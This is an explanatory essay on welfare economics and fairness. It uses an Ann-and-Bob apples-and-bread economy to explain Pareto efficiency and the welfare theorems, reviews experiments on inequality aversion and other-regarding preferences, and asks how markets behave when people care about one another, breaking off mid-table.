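# Fairness and distributive justice in welfare economics when people are not purely self-interested

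## What welfare economics assumes about people and what it counts as an improvement

Welfare economics is the study of how to judge economic outcomes, including when one way of dividing goods, work and income is better than another. Part of that task is what philosophers call distributive justice, the question of who should get what. Economists have mostly assumed that people care only about their own share, and much of what they have proved depends on that assumption. Lecturers on MIT OpenCourseWare teach the central theorems with two people and two goods, which are enough to illustrate them.

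### Ann, Bob, apples and bread

Ann and Bob have 12 apples and 12 loaves between them. A bundle is what one person receives, so (6, 6) means 6 apples and 6 loaves. An allocation lists each person's bundle. The equal split, for example, is the allocation that gives each of them (6, 6).

Economists require a person's preferences, meaning their ranking of the options, to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual defence of transitivity, the "money pump". Imagine someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and who will pay a dollar for each swap to something they like better. Starting with Z,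 they pay for Y, pay again for X, then pay a third time to get Z back, so they end up with what they started with and three dollars less.

A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. If Ann's utility from *a* apples and *b* loaves is a^(2/3)b^(1/3), and Bob's is a^(1/3)b^(2/3), then Ann leans towards apples and Bob towards bread. Only the order of the numbers matters. Cubing Ann's utility gives a²b, which ranks every pair of bundles the same way and so works equally well as her utility function. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons assumed that people maximise their happiness, but economists of the early twentieth century, including Vilfredo Pareto, dropped that assumption and kept only the ranking.

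At the equal split, both have a utility of 6. Ann would give up about two loaves for one more apple, while Bob would give up an apple for about half a loaf, so both can gain from a trade. Suppose Ann gives Bob two loaves for two apples. She now has 8 apples and 4 loaves, and Bob has 4 apples and 8 loaves. Ann's utility is 8^(2/3) × 4^(1/3), or about 6.35, and Bob's is the same. Both are better off by their own rankings, and we can tell this without comparing Ann's satisfaction with Bob's.

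Economists call a change like this, which makes somebody better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off, a Pareto improvement. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement. The traded allocation is efficient because Ann and Bob would both swap apples for loaves at one for one, so no further trade could help one without hurting the other. Many other allocations are also efficient. If Ann has *a* apples, the division is efficient when she also has 4a/(16 − a) loaves and Bob has the rest. These allocations range from Ann having nothing to Ann having everything.

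### Markets and the two welfare theorems

Ann and Bob could have reached the same trade without bargaining. If an apple and a loaf each cost 1, each person's equal share is worth 12. The best bundle Ann can buy for 12 is (8, 4), and the best Bob can buy is (4, 8). Together they buy the 12 apples and 12 loaves available. This is a competitive equilibrium, in which nobody can influence the prices, everybody buys the best bundle they can afford, and demand matches supply.

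By the first welfare theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete, with a price for every good, and preferences are "locally non-satiated" (Hammond 1997, *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*). Locally non-satiated means that for any bundle, there is some tiny change its owner would prefer. Without non-satiation, we can conclude only that no feasible alternative makes everyone better off at once.

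We can illustrate the proof with Ann and Bob. Any bundle Ann prefers to (8, 4) must cost more than 12, or she would have bought it. Any bundle she likes just as well must cost at least 12, or she could have used the leftover money to get a slightly better one. The same reasoning applies to Bob. An allocation that was better for one and no worse for the other would therefore cost more than 24, but all the apples and loaves together cost only 24, so no such allocation exists.

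Another condition, easy to miss because it is in the notation, is that Ann's utility depends only on her own bundle. The University of Pittsburgh's *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which this condition fails. Person A dislikes B's consumption of the first good, so A's utility is the product of A's own two quantities minus B's quantity of that good. B's utility is the product of B's own quantities. There are two units of each good, and the market settles with each person holding one of each, which gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. If A instead held (5/4, 2/3) and B held (3/4, 4/3), A's utility would rise to 1/12 and B's would stay at 1. The market outcome is inefficient because the prices give B no reason to take account of A's dislike. Economists call such an effect an externality, and the section on markets among people who care about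 each other returns to it.

The second welfare theorem is the converse of the first. Any efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if the government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on what people go on to do. For example, the target might be the efficient allocation in which Ann has 4 apples and 1⅓ loaves. If an apple is priced at two-thirds of a loaf and the transfers leave Ann with a fifth of the total wealth, she and Bob will reach that allocation by trading.

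This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Preferences must be convex, which roughly means that a blend of two bundles is never worse than the less attractive one. Production must also be convex, which rules out increasing returns to scale. Hammond adds conditions to rule out extreme concentrations of wealth, and warns that even after the right transfers the market may have several equilibria, some much less desirable than the target.

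Hausman connects the second theorem with many economists' preference for focusing on efficiency and leaving justice to others. The theorem shows that the two aims are compatible in theory, but no actual economy has been in perfectly competitive equilibrium, and governments rarely know enough about individuals to design transfers that don't distort behaviour.

### Why the Pareto principle settles so little

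The underlying principle is modest. As *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) states it, if every individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the preferred one. Hardly anyone objects to this principle as long as preferences concern people's own lives and are reasonably well informed, but it rarely applies.

The traded allocation and the one in which Ann has 4 apples and 1⅓ loaves are both efficient. Ann prefers the first and Bob the second, so the Pareto principle does not rank them. It also does not rank the equal split against giving everything to Ann, although only the latter is efficient. Efficiency rules out only waste, meaning missed chances to benefit someone without making anyone else worse off. Hammond describes a dictator who consumes everything except what it takes to keep the slaves alive. This arrangement is efficient if nobody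 can gain without somebody else losing. Hausman compares two distributions of food among people who always want more of it. The one in which millions starve and nothing goes to waste is efficient, while the one in which nobody starves but some food spoils is inefficient.

Real policies nearly always have losers, which is why the economist Marc Fleurbaey writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* that the Pareto principle "remains generally silent". Earlier writers such as Arthur Pigou had been willing to compare one person's utility with another's. The "new" welfare economists of the 1930s deliberately gave up such comparisons, which left them with the Pareto principle.

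In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor tried to extend it by counting a change as an improvement if the gainers *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This test can give contradictory results. If we start from the equal split and move three apples and three loaves from Ann to Bob, she has (3, 3) and he has (9, 9). Bob could compensate Ann with five apples and a loaf, which would put them at (8, 4) and (4, 8), better for both than the equal split, so the change passes. But returning to the equal split also passes. Ann gains from the return, and she could compensate Bob with two apples and four loaves. She would have (4, 2) and he would have (8, 10), with utilities of about 3.17 and 9.28 against the 3 and 9 they had before the return. Each allocation therefore counts as an improvement on the other. Tibor Scitovsky had identified this kind of contradiction by 1941. Fleurbaey also objects on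 moral grounds that the possibility of compensation is little comfort to a loser who never receives any. Practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still use very similar tests.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Rational economic man" combines at least four ideas, and a person can accept any one of them without the others, though critics of economics often attack it as a single idea.

*People have consistent preferences.* Their rankings are complete and transitive, but can be about anything. Hausman discusses a bargaining experiment that shows why it matters what people are ranking. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other player refuses, the pot shrinks to $5 and the refuser makes the next proposal. Players commonly turn down $3 and then propose an even split of the $5, which would give them $2.50. If they care only about money, they have preferred less of it to more. If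 they are ranking deals and consider an unfair deal worse than a fair one, their choices are consistent. But any pattern of choice can be made to look consistent if the options can be described freely enough, so the philosopher John Broome argues that a theory of rationality must limit how finely people may distinguish options.

*People maximise.* They choose an available option that they rank at least as high as every other. Someone could have an orderly ranking and not act on it. For example, Bob might rank keeping the bread above sharing it, but share it anyway because he promised to.

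Nothing so far implies that people's preferences are selfish. Becker (1992), in his Nobel lecture, insisted that the people in his models maximise welfare as they themselves conceive it, whether they are "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". In the apples-and-bread economy, Ann was selfish only because the formula for her utility contained nothing but her own apples and loaves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, treats a social state as a list with one entry per person and defines a person's utility as self-centred if it varies only with that person's own entry. Economists also call such preferences self-regarding. Other-regarding preferences are preferences over whole allocations, in which other people's entries matter as well.

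*Society should maximise total utility.* This is a moral claim, and ordinary utility functions cannot support it. With the formulas above, total utility is about 12.7 at the traded allocation and 12 if Ann gets everything (12 for her and 0 for Bob), so the traded allocation has the higher total. Cubing both utility functions changes nobody's rankings, but the totals become 512 for the traded allocation and 1,728 for giving everything to Ann. Adding utilities makes sense only if there is reason to think that Ann's units measure the same thing as Bob's, and their rankings alone give no such reason. Hausman notes that few economists defend maximising the total, with John Harsanyi a prominent exception.

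The sections that follow all assume that preferences are consistent. The section on how much people care about what others receive drops the assumption of selfishness, as does the next section, on markets. The section on acting on principle drops maximisation. The sections on envy-freeness, unequal talents and ranking allocations without comparing utilities do not use total utility, and the section on social welfare functions treats it as one rule among several.

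### The convention of self-centred preferences

Most welfare economists know that people care about one another, but they leave those feelings out when judging how well off people are. Fleurbaey gives the standard reason, which is that if altruism and jealousy counted, the allocation of resources would depend on "the contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings among the population". The planner might give Bob less bread because he takes pleasure in Ann's good fortune, or because Ann is spiteful toward him.

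Manski quotes the passage and comments that Fleurbaey "only remarked that this assumption simplifies analysis". That seems wrong, because Fleurbaey's reason is a moral one about which facts ought to affect a person's share, and it would hold even if the mathematics of other-regarding preferences were easy. But Manski is right that Fleurbaey does not present the convention as a realistic picture of people. In the same entry, Fleurbaey says that economists who study behaviour are right to investigate generosity and reciprocity. Manski sides with critics such as Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who argue that respecting people's preferences means respecting the other-regarding ones too (this dispute is discussed in its own section below).

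Fleurbaey and Maniquet follow the convention in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, where they aim to respect each individual's preferences over "his or her own consumption, work, leisure and so on". Older texts are less clear. When Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory in 1951, he left it ambiguous whether the rankings to be combined were tastes over one's own consumption or ethical judgements about whole allocations. One person's tastes and ethical judgements can differ. Ann may like (8, 4) better than any smaller bundle and still think the world would be better if she had less and Bob had more.

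If a thirteenth loaf turns up and goes to Bob, whether this is a Pareto improvement depends on which preferences count. If only self-regarding preferences count, it is, since Bob gains and Ann's bundle is unchanged. If Ann resents Bob's luck and her resentment counts, the Pareto principle no longer ranks the two situations. Counting other-regarding preferences also weakens the link between preference and welfare. Hausman points out that economists can treat preferences as good evidence of what benefits people when those people are self-interested and judge their own interests well. Someone who gives up comfort for another person's sake gets what they prefer but may be worse off.

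So the convention leaves several questions open. Experiments are needed to find out how many people have other-regarding preferences and how strong those preferences are. The first theorem assumes such preferences away, so it is unclear whether markets still produce efficient allocations among people who have them. It is also unclear how a fairness test such as envy-freeness, which requires that Ann not prefer Bob's bundle to her own, would apply if Ann had views about both bundles at once. And if people's feelings about each other are to count, someone has to decide whether spiteful feelings count too.

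## How much people care about what others receive

Economists measure how much people care about one another mostly by giving strangers real money to divide. Participants usually play once and never learn who the other person is, so they can't expect a favour in return for being generous. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review three decades of this work and conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. Each had earlier helped build one of two rival models of what the other people care about.

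### Two games and six motives

In a dictator game, the experimenter gives Ann $10 and she decides how much of it, if any, to pass to Bob, who has no say. In an ultimatum game, Ann proposes a split and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, Ann keeps everything in the dictator game, and in the ultimatum game she offers the smallest sum possible, which Bob accepts. In experiments, dictators give away about 20 per cent on average. In ultimatum games, many responders turn down uneven offers, and the average responder's share is about 40 per cent of the money.

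Ann might share, and Bob might refuse, for several reasons. An altruist values other people's gains, whether those people are richer or poorer than she is. Inequality-averse people dislike gaps in both directions, so they value the gains of anyone behind them and resent the gains of anyone ahead. Someone concerned for the worst-off wants to raise the smallest payoff in the group. Spiteful people value other people's losses, whoever is ahead. A reciprocator responds to conduct as well as payoffs, returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm.

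The table gives what each motive predicts, assuming it is strong enough to outweigh the money at stake.

| Motive | As dictator | As responder to a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Gives nothing | Accepts |
| Altruism | Gives | Accepts, since a rejection hurts both |
| Inequality aversion | Gives, up to half | Rejects |
| Concern for the worst-off | Gives, up to half | Accepts, since a rejection leaves both with nothing |
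| Spite | Gives nothing | Rejects |
| Reciprocity | Gives nothing, since the recipient has done nothing to repay | Rejects if the proposer chose the split, accepts if a lottery did |

Only inequality aversion predicts both giving and rejecting low offers on its own, but a population of altruists and reciprocators would also do both, and one person can have several motives. Some people may also share because they think anyone in their position ought to, which is discussed in the section on acting on principle. Generous offers in the ultimatum game are the weakest evidence of people's motives, because a selfish Ann who expects Bob to reject a low offer will make a decent one.

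### Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, where *x* is the person's own money and *y* is the other's, it is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α measures how much each dollar of being behind bothers a person, and β does the same for being ahead. In larger groups, each penalty is an average over all the other members. Someone with α and β both at zero is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, so that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains these limits. With a β of 1 or more, a person who is ahead would get nothing out of their own money and would do best to give it all away. A β below 0 would mean they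 enjoyed being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt thought such people exist but left them out for simplicity.

Suppose Ann offers Bob a share *s* of a pie worth 1, with *s* below a half. If he accepts, he has *s* and she has 1 − s, so he is behind by 1 − 2s and his utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If he rejects, both have nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

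The smallest share he accepts is one third with an α of 1 and two fifths with an α of 2. It stays below a half however large α is, so nobody in this model rejects an equal split.

The same formula fits the bargainers from the previous section who turned down $3 out of $10 and then proposed an even split of the remaining $5. A player who took the $3 would be $4 behind, with a utility of 3 − 4α. An even split gives a utility of 2.50, which is higher if α is greater than one eighth.

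The model fits dictator games less well. If Ann keeps a share *x* of at least a half, her utility is x − β(2x − 1). This rises with *x* when β is below a half and falls when β is above it, so the model predicts that she gives either nothing or exactly half. Dictators in experiments often give something in between. Later versions of the model allow for this by making the penalty grow faster than the gap.

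The model can also explain why people who dislike inequality sometimes act as if they didn't. Suppose Ann offers 3 per cent of the pie to two competing responders, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both accept. One of them, Bob, expects the other to accept. If Bob rejects, Ann still takes her 97 per cent and he gets nothing. If he accepts, he has an even chance of getting 3 per cent and being slightly less far behind. He does better to accept no matter how high his α is. Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which beliefs of this kind were a main reason why competing responders accepted such low offers. A few responders who reject low offers can also make selfish proposers generous. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness*, argue that fairness concerns can shift outcomes in markets, politics and organisations even if only some people have them, for example when workers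 put in less effort after a pay cut they think unfair.

### Charness and Rabin's rival model

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people care about their own money and about a simple measure of everybody's welfare:

U = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)·(x + y)].

Here λ is the weight on everybody's welfare, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off person and the total. Unlike in Fehr and Schmidt's model, another person's gain never counts against an allocation, even when that person is already ahead.

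The two models differ when a chooser can have 400 for each player, or take 375 and let the other player have 750. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the chooser always takes the equal option, because it is worth 400 and the unequal one is worth 375 − 375α, which is lower for any α the model allows. In Charness and Rabin's model, the chooser gives up 25 so that the other player gets 350 more whenever λ(1 − δ) is more than 1/14. Charness and Rabin ran 29 such games and allocation tasks with about 220 undergraduates. In this game, half of the choosers took the unequal option, which Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot explain.

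In another task, the chooser got 400 either way and decided whether the other player got 400 or 750. Of the choosers, 69 per cent picked 750. Fehr and Charness point out that this is weaker evidence of generosity, because a selfish person would be indifferent and might have picked either. The remaining 31 per cent are hard to explain with Charness and Rabin's formula, since anyone with a positive λ and a δ below 1 should have picked 750. The formula also cannot explain why Bob would reject a low offer, since rejecting it costs both players money, so Charness and Rabin needed reciprocity to explain that.

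Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested these motives in 2004 with about 380 economics and business students. Each student chose among ways of paying a group of three, with their own payment the same in every option. The students cared about the total and about the worst-off person, but inequality itself made no significant difference. Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt then found that most economics and business students put the total ahead of equality, while most students of other subjects and junior bank employees put equality first. Which model fit better therefore depended partly on who took part.

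### The mix of types

Rudolf Kerschbamer designed a test that doesn't assume either model. Participants repeatedly choose between an equal split and an unequal one that puts them either ahead or behind, and the cost to them of helping or hurting the other person varies. Altruists will pay to help when ahead, when behind, or both, and never pay to reduce the other person's money. Inequality-averse people pay to help when ahead and to hurt when behind. Fehr and Charness collected the results of several studies that used the test, and the table shows some of them.

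| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 students, Austria | 33.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 48.9% |
| 280 students, Germany | 29.3% | 9.3% | 1.8% | 58.3% |
| 885 people, Denmark | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 people, United States | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| 2,794 people, Germany | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |

Selfish people make up 29 to 58 per cent of the student samples but only 5 to 20 per cent of the broad ones. Since early laboratory work relied heavily on students, it probably made people look more selfish and less bothered by inequality than they are. But the broad samples also differ widely, with more than three times as many altruists in Denmark as in Germany, so no single row can be taken as the human average.

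Three other studies used a statistical procedure to determine the number of groups and assign people to them. They covered 3,691 people in Denmark and two Swiss samples of 816 and 916. All three found an altruistic group (30 to 34 per cent), an inequality-averse group (37 to 51 per cent) and a mostly selfish group (15 to 33 per cent). Spiteful people were too few and too varied to form a separate group.

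The shares do not measure how strong the feelings are. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) estimated this in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* by pooling 85 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 26 articles. The mean α was 0.426, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.240 and 0.620. The mean β was 0.290, with the same probability that the true value lies between 0.212 and 0.366. A later version, reported by Fehr and Charness, pools 297 estimates from 41 articles and gives means of 0.533 for α and 0.326 for β.

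An α of 0.533 implies that Bob would reject any offer below about 26 per cent. A β of 0.326 implies that Ann would give nothing as a dictator, because it is below a half, but dictators give away about 20 per cent on average. The average person in the meta-analysis therefore cannot represent the whole population, and the giving has to come from people with a much higher β or from a nonlinear penalty for inequality.

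### What people judge fair between others

Suppose a dictator keeps $7.50 out of $10. She may think that she should share equally and find it hard to do, or she may think that $7.50 is rightly hers. In 2007 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues wrote down a utility function that separates the two:

U = y − w(y − m)²/(2X).

Here *y* is what she keeps, *X* is the total, *m* is the amount she considers her fair share, and *w* is the weight she puts on fairness. She does best by keeping *m* + *X*/*w*, or *X* if that is smaller. If the total is $10, she keeps $7.50 when she thinks $5 is fair and has a *w* of 4. She also keeps almost exactly $7.50 when she thinks $7.50 is fair and has a very large *w*. Fehr and Charness complain that researchers too often classify people as selfish for not sharing when they may think that sharing would be unfair.

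Cappelen and colleagues had students invest money and randomly assigned each a return of either four times or twice the investment. Pairs of students then pooled what they had produced, and each proposed a division. If one student invested 100 at the high rate and produced 400, and the other invested 50 at the low rate and produced 100, an egalitarian would give each of them 250. A meritocrat, who rewards the choice to invest but not the lucky rate, would give the first student about 333. A libertarian, who thinks people should keep what they have produced, luck included, would give the first student 400. The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were egalitarians, 38.1 per cent meritocrats and 18.4 per cent libertarians. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, 22.5 per cent were egalitarians, 42.5 per cent meritocrats and 35 per cent libertarians.

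These students were still dividing money that was partly their own. Researchers can remove self-interest by asking a spectator, who gains nothing either way, to divide money between two other people. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds made both kinds of choice. Each teenager divided 100 kroner with another participant when both had earned 50, and on average gave away between 25 and 50 kroner. As spectators, they decided whether to equalise the earnings of two others, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Teenagers from the poorest and least educated families equalised more often than the rest, but they kept no more or less when dividing their own money.

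*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest spectator experiment, for which the polling company Gallup interviewed more than 65,000 people in 60 countries in 2018. Each person acted as a spectator and decided what a real pair of workers received for a job done online. One worker had $6 and the other had nothing, and the spectator could leave this alone, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the more productive worker had won. For a third group a lottery had decided, but half of any money they moved would be lost, so they could change the split only to $3.60 and $1.20 or to $2 each.

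Almås and colleagues scored each decision by dividing the gap between the two workers' payments by their total, which for two people works like the Gini index of inequality. Leaving all $6 with one worker scores 1 and an equal split scores 0. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports an average of 0.366 when luck determined who earned the money, 0.678 when productivity did, and 0.417 when luck did but redistribution was wasteful. Switching from luck to merit therefore raised the average about six times as much as losing half the money transferred. Most of these spectators were not very interested in efficiency, although economists usually present redistribution as a trade-off between efficiency and equality.

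Spectators in different countries disagreed mainly about inequality caused by luck. When a lottery decided the outcome, spectators in Norway left the least inequality and those in China left the most. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study. Meritocrats were more common in rich countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person. An earlier comparison of the United States and Norway by the same research group found about the same share of meritocrats in both. Americans accepted more inequality because more of them were libertarians and fewer were egalitarians.

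Each spectator made only one decision, so nobody can tell which individuals were meritocrats. Almås and colleagues instead infer the shares by comparing groups. They take the share who equalise even when one worker did better as the egalitarians, the share who accept inequality even when it came from a lottery as the libertarians, and the remainder as the meritocrats. This works only if hardly anyone accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit. The word "luck" may also mean different things in different places. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway, in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a purpose behind every event. Even if the answers are accurate, they show what people think is fair, and the section on ethical theory discusses whether that is evidence about what is fair.

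### Stakes, stability and wording

Researchers have repeated several of the games for sums of up to $10,000 and still found people who gave money away or paid to punish, although critics often object that people are generous only when little is at stake. These results don't show that the behaviour is equally strong at all stakes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies something much stronger, that Bob's threshold is the same share of the pie for $10 as for $10,000. Fehr and Charness add that small stakes are worth studying anyway, because everyday life is full of small favours and slights. Choices in the games also correlate with people's political views. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, ran games and surveys in the United States and five European countries, and found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed greatly in their support for taxes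 and transfers.

People may also give because the experimenter is watching. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported that dictators kept more when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Later researchers suspected that the elaborate secrecy had made participants doubt the recipient existed. Others who hid the choices from the experimenter found only small and insignificant effects.

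The instability of the parameters is harder to answer. In the meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness report, the mean α is 0.266 in dictator experiments and 0.727 in games where both players act. The first estimate implies a smallest acceptable offer of about 17 per cent, and the second about 30 per cent. If α described a fixed taste for equality, it should not depend on the game. Fehr and Charness reply that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents, so dictator experiments are the cleaner measure. That is reasonable, but it implies that behaviour in the ultimatum game reflects something besides inequality aversion, and reciprocity is the obvious candidate.

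The dictator estimates also conflict with one of the model's assumptions, since their mean β of 0.387 is larger than their mean α. Gächter and colleagues, who repeated an earlier experiment with several groups of participants, likewise found that aversion to being ahead was often stronger than aversion to being behind. People's stated dislike of inequality was only weakly related to how they played. The mix of types seems more stable than the parameters. When researchers gave Kerschbamer's test to the same German panel in 2016 and 2018, the inequality-averse share went from 65 to 68 per cent and the altruistic share from 13 to 12 per cent. However, individuals could have changed type without changing these shares much.

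The wording of the question also affects people's answers. In *Dissecting Inequality-Averse Preferences*, Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues (2021) asked more than 1,800 first-year students in Uruguay to choose an imaginary society for a grandchild, a method related to the surveys in the section on social welfare functions. Students who read no extra message would give up about 2 per cent of income to reduce inequality by 10 per cent. Those who read that incomes in the society came from luck were much more averse to inequality than those who read that incomes came from effort. Answers also depended on whether the grandchild would be at the top, the middle or the bottom.

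A defender can say that the messages about luck and effort gave students information, not just different wording, because they explained where the inequality came from, which a meritocrat wants to know. But this defence gives up the idea that people have a single ranking of allocations. If the same spectator would equalise $6 and $0 after a lottery but not after a contest, a utility function that contains only the two amounts cannot describe her. Treating "$6 won" and "$6 earned" as different options would make her consistent again. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* goes further and considers preferences that depend on the words used to describe the options. Both approaches face John Broome's demand, from the previous section, for a limit on how finely people may distinguish options.

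## Markets among people who care about each other

Most participants in the experiments gave up money to help another person or to avoid an unfair outcome, but the first welfare theorem assumes that nobody has such concerns. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) worked out how much of the theory of competitive markets holds without that assumption. Under conditions that fit both the Fehr–Schmidt and the Charness–Rabin models, people who care about each other buy what selfish people would buy. The resulting allocation can still be inefficient, because they may all prefer a division of income that no market will produce.

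### Why caring people can buy what selfish people buy

Ann's preferences are separable if she ranks her own bundles the same way whatever Bob has. If she prefers (8, 4) to (6, 6) when Bob is poor, she also prefers it when he is rich, though she may care a great deal whether he is poor or rich. Economists write such preferences as V(*m*, others), where *m* is Ann's internal utility, a number that depends only on her own bundle, and "others" is what everyone else has. V must rise whenever *m* rises and what others have stays the same.

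Suppose Ann's internal utility is a^(2/3)b^(1/3), as in the first section, and her overall utility is her internal utility plus half of Bob's. Apples and loaves cost 1 each, and she has 12 to spend. In a competitive market she cannot influence prices, so her purchases don't affect what Bob can afford or what he chooses. Half of his internal utility is then a fixed number, and adding it to each of her options doesn't change how she ranks them. She therefore maximises her own internal utility by buying (8, 4). Bob buys (4, 8) for the same reason. The prices that cleared the market for selfish people therefore clear it again, with the same allocation.

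If Ann were spiteful and subtracted half of Bob's internal utility, she would still buy (8, 4). In general, the rate at which she will swap loaves for apples is the ratio of their marginal utilities. Each marginal utility is the good's effect on *m* multiplied by the effect of *m* on V. The effect of *m* on V is the same for both goods, so it cancels, and the rate depends only on her tastes for her own consumption.

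Two people would have some power over prices, but Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that taking prices as given is close to the best anyone can do in a large economy. The requirement that V rise with *m* matters more, and Fehr and Schmidt's limit on β ensures that it holds. Without that limit, someone ahead of everyone else might throw bread away instead of eating it, which would change the market outcome.

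The converse also holds, provided that demand changes smoothly with prices and income. If Ann's purchases never depend on what others have, economists can use a theorem of Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa to reconstruct from those purchases a utility function that depends only on her own bundle, and her full preferences must be separable.

An altruistic Ann, a selfish Ann and a spiteful Ann therefore make the same purchases at every price and every income, so an economist cannot use market data to tell them apart. Schmidt (2009), in *Social Preferences and Competition*, describes a 1986 laboratory market run by Charles Holt and colleagues in which all buyers valued a good equally and all sellers had the same costs. When there were too many sellers, theory predicted that buyers would get the whole gain from trade, and after a few rounds they did. Many participants consider such outcomes very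 unfair, but an economist could not have learned this from the trades alone.

### What becomes of the welfare theorems

The first welfare theorem holds in a weaker form. An allocation is internally efficient if no feasible change raises anyone's internal utility without lowering someone else's. When preferences are separable, every market equilibrium is internally efficient, because it is also an equilibrium among selfish people with those internal utilities. But the equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient by people's full preferences.

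*Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (Heidhues and Riedel, 2007) gives an example of two altruists who share two units of each of two goods. Each person's internal utility is the cube root of the product of their two quantities, and each adds 0.9 times the other's internal utility to their own. If the first person owns everything, the second has nothing to trade, and their utilities are about 1.59 and 1.43. If the first person gives the second a twentieth of each good, both utilities rise, to about 1.73 and 1.60. If both people were selfish, any division that gave each person as much of one good as of the other would be efficient, even if one person had everything. For these altruists, such a division is efficient only if each person gets roughly 42 to 58 per cent of each good.

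In this example the rich person would gladly make the gift unprompted, so a charity box would fix the problem. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite a more general result by John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis that equilibria are almost always inefficient when people with separable preferences are affected by one another's consumption.

The second theorem, that any efficient allocation can be a market equilibrium after suitable transfers, can also fail. In what Dufwenberg and colleagues call a "hateful society", two people each have a utility equal to their own internal utility minus twice the other's. Their utilities add up to minus the sum of their internal utilities, so anything either of them consumes lowers the total. If both consume nothing, no change can help one without hurting the other, so letting all the food rot is Pareto efficient. But no market would produce that outcome, because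 each would buy food for themselves.

Dufwenberg and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called social monotonicity, which requires that if the economy gains more of every good, the extra can be shared in a way that makes everybody better off by their own full preferences. Fehr–Schmidt preferences satisfy it because sharing the extra so that all internal utilities rise equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Moderate spite can also satisfy it. If each of two people subtracted only half of the other's internal utility from their own, an equal rise would still benefit both.

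The second theorem still holds under this condition, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose an allocation is Pareto efficient but not internally efficient. Then some feasible alternative gives everyone a higher internal utility. We can take goods away from each person in the alternative until their internal utility falls to its original level. By social monotonicity, the leftover goods can be distributed in a way that makes everyone better off than in the original allocation. The original allocation was therefore not Pareto efficient, contrary to the assumption. So every Pareto efficient allocation is internally efficient, and by the ordinary second theorem, applied to people's internal tastes, it can be reached with lump-sum transfers and markets.

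This proof works only if people care about each other's internal utility, meaning how well off others are by their own standards. The lecture-note example in the first section violates that condition because A dislikes B's consumption of the first good. Efficiency there requires A to hold more of the first good than A would choose to keep at market prices, so wealth transfers alone cannot achieve it.

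People may also care about what others could have bought. In an example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, Adam is allergic to apples and buys pears, while Eve spends a larger budget on apples. Adam does not want Eve's apples, but he may envy her budget, which would have bought him more pears. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that when people care about their own consumption and everyone's budgets, an equilibrium is efficient, given its prices, exactly when no redistribution of income would benefit some people and harm nobody. In equilibrium everyone already has the best bundle their budget allows, and firms earn as much as they can. Any improvement must therefore come from changing budgets, which at fixed prices means changing incomes.

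The restriction to fixed prices is necessary because an economy can have several equilibria. An altruist and a selfish neighbour might both prefer an equilibrium in which the neighbour consumes more and the altruist less.

### When nobody wants to give alone

Suppose two people have 100 each and a third has 10, and all three have Fehr–Schmidt preferences with α and β both equal to 0.8. Each rich person is 90 ahead of the poor person and level with the other rich person, so each has a utility of 100 − 0.8 × 90/2 = 64. The table shows what happens when the rich give money to the poor person.

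| Gifts | First rich person | Second rich person | Poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 64.0 | −62.0 |
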